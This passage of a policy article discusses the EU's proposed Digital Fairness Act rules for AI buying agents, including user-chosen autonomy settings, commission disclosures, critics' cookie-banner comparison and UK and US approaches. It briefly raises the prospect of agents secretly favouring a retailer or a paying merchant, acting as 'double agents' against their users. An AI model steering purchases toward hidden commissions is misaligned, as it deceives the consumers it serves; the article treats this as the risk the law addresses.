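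An assistant that buys from the store that runs it is a harder case, because the store has an obvious interest in the sale. If this counts as a conflict of interest, the assistant would always need confirmation to buy, and the third setting would be meaningless for it. If it doesn't count, a large retailer's agent could favour the retailer's own goods and buy them without asking, while a neutral agent that earned a 1% commission would have to ask. Consumers do at least know whose assistant they are using when it is the store's own.

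Article 26 doesn't apply to financial services, so it would cover an agent that orders toner but apparently not one that takes out a loan or buys insurance, where a mistake could cost far more. Article 27 relaxes some duties to provide information when both sides of a transaction are automated, which makes sense if no person is there to read it.

Breaching these duties would itself be an unfair commercial practice, so a regulator wouldn't have to show that consumers had been misled. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover in some cross-border cases. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must first agree on a text, and neither had taken a position as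 of November 12.

### New rules or existing law

Some of the pressure for specific rules came from outside the Commission. MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025) summarises a paper in which the legal scholar Christoph Busch argued that the Act had to cover buying agents explicitly. He warned that without tailored safeguards, consumers would be vulnerable and companies that build agents would face legal uncertainty. The Commission's impact assessment draws on his work. Dolejš reports that Busch now considers the provisions on agents the most innovative part of the proposal and sees the duty of disclosure as a way to stop agents from becoming "double agents".

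The Portuguese consumer association DECO made a similar case in its *Position Paper DFA* (2025). It said consumers often don't know that a chatbot or virtual assistant has formed a contract for them, and that default settings may have nudged or misled them into it. DECO asked for explicit consent suited to digital services. Article 26 addresses the complaint about defaults fairly directly, because a provider couldn't preselect full autonomy and leave users to notice.

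Critics of the proposal worry that it leaves too much to the consumer. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) compares parts of it to cookie banners, which gave people a legal choice but buried it under so many prompts that they came to resent the law. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, is criticizing Article 17, which covers addictive features such as autoplay, and leaves the rules on agents for separate analysis. Article 17 mostly requires companies to let users turn such features off. The Commission considered having them off by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models.

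The comparison with cookie banners only partly fits Article 26. Cookie banners repeat the same low-stakes question on every site, whereas users would choose a setting once for each agent, and confirmations concern real money. The comparison fits the commission notices better, since those could appear with every order and look much alike. The Commission could reduce the risk that users ignore them by requiring each notice to state how much the merchant pays and what the best alternative without a commission would have cost. A notice that another store sells the usual cartridge for $70 would be harder to ignore than a general statement about partners.

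Legal scholars haven't settled on a view. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) credits the proposal with significant advances overall, but lists AI agents among the areas where it is still unclear whether consumers would get a high level of protection.

Britain has so far relied more on existing laws. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) announces a joint statement by four regulators, including the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, and the data protection regulator. The statement, published on October 30, sets out how existing laws apply to personal AI agents and how the four regulators will work together as more people use them. This approach is fast because general bans on misleading customers already cover an agent that hides a commission, but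 those bans are less suited to deciding how often an honest agent has to ask its user.

In the United States, Senator Warner wants agents to operate like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. His draft bill includes a duty to respect users' reasonable expectations, but providers would have to work out when that means asking. Article 26 is more specific, but a toner buyer who had chosen to confirm only orders above $150 couldn't use it to complain about a smaller order unless the seller had paid for the sale. A general duty covers more cases, but a provider can't know in advance exactly what it requires. Under Article 26, the provider can build three settings into an app and show a regulator that they work.
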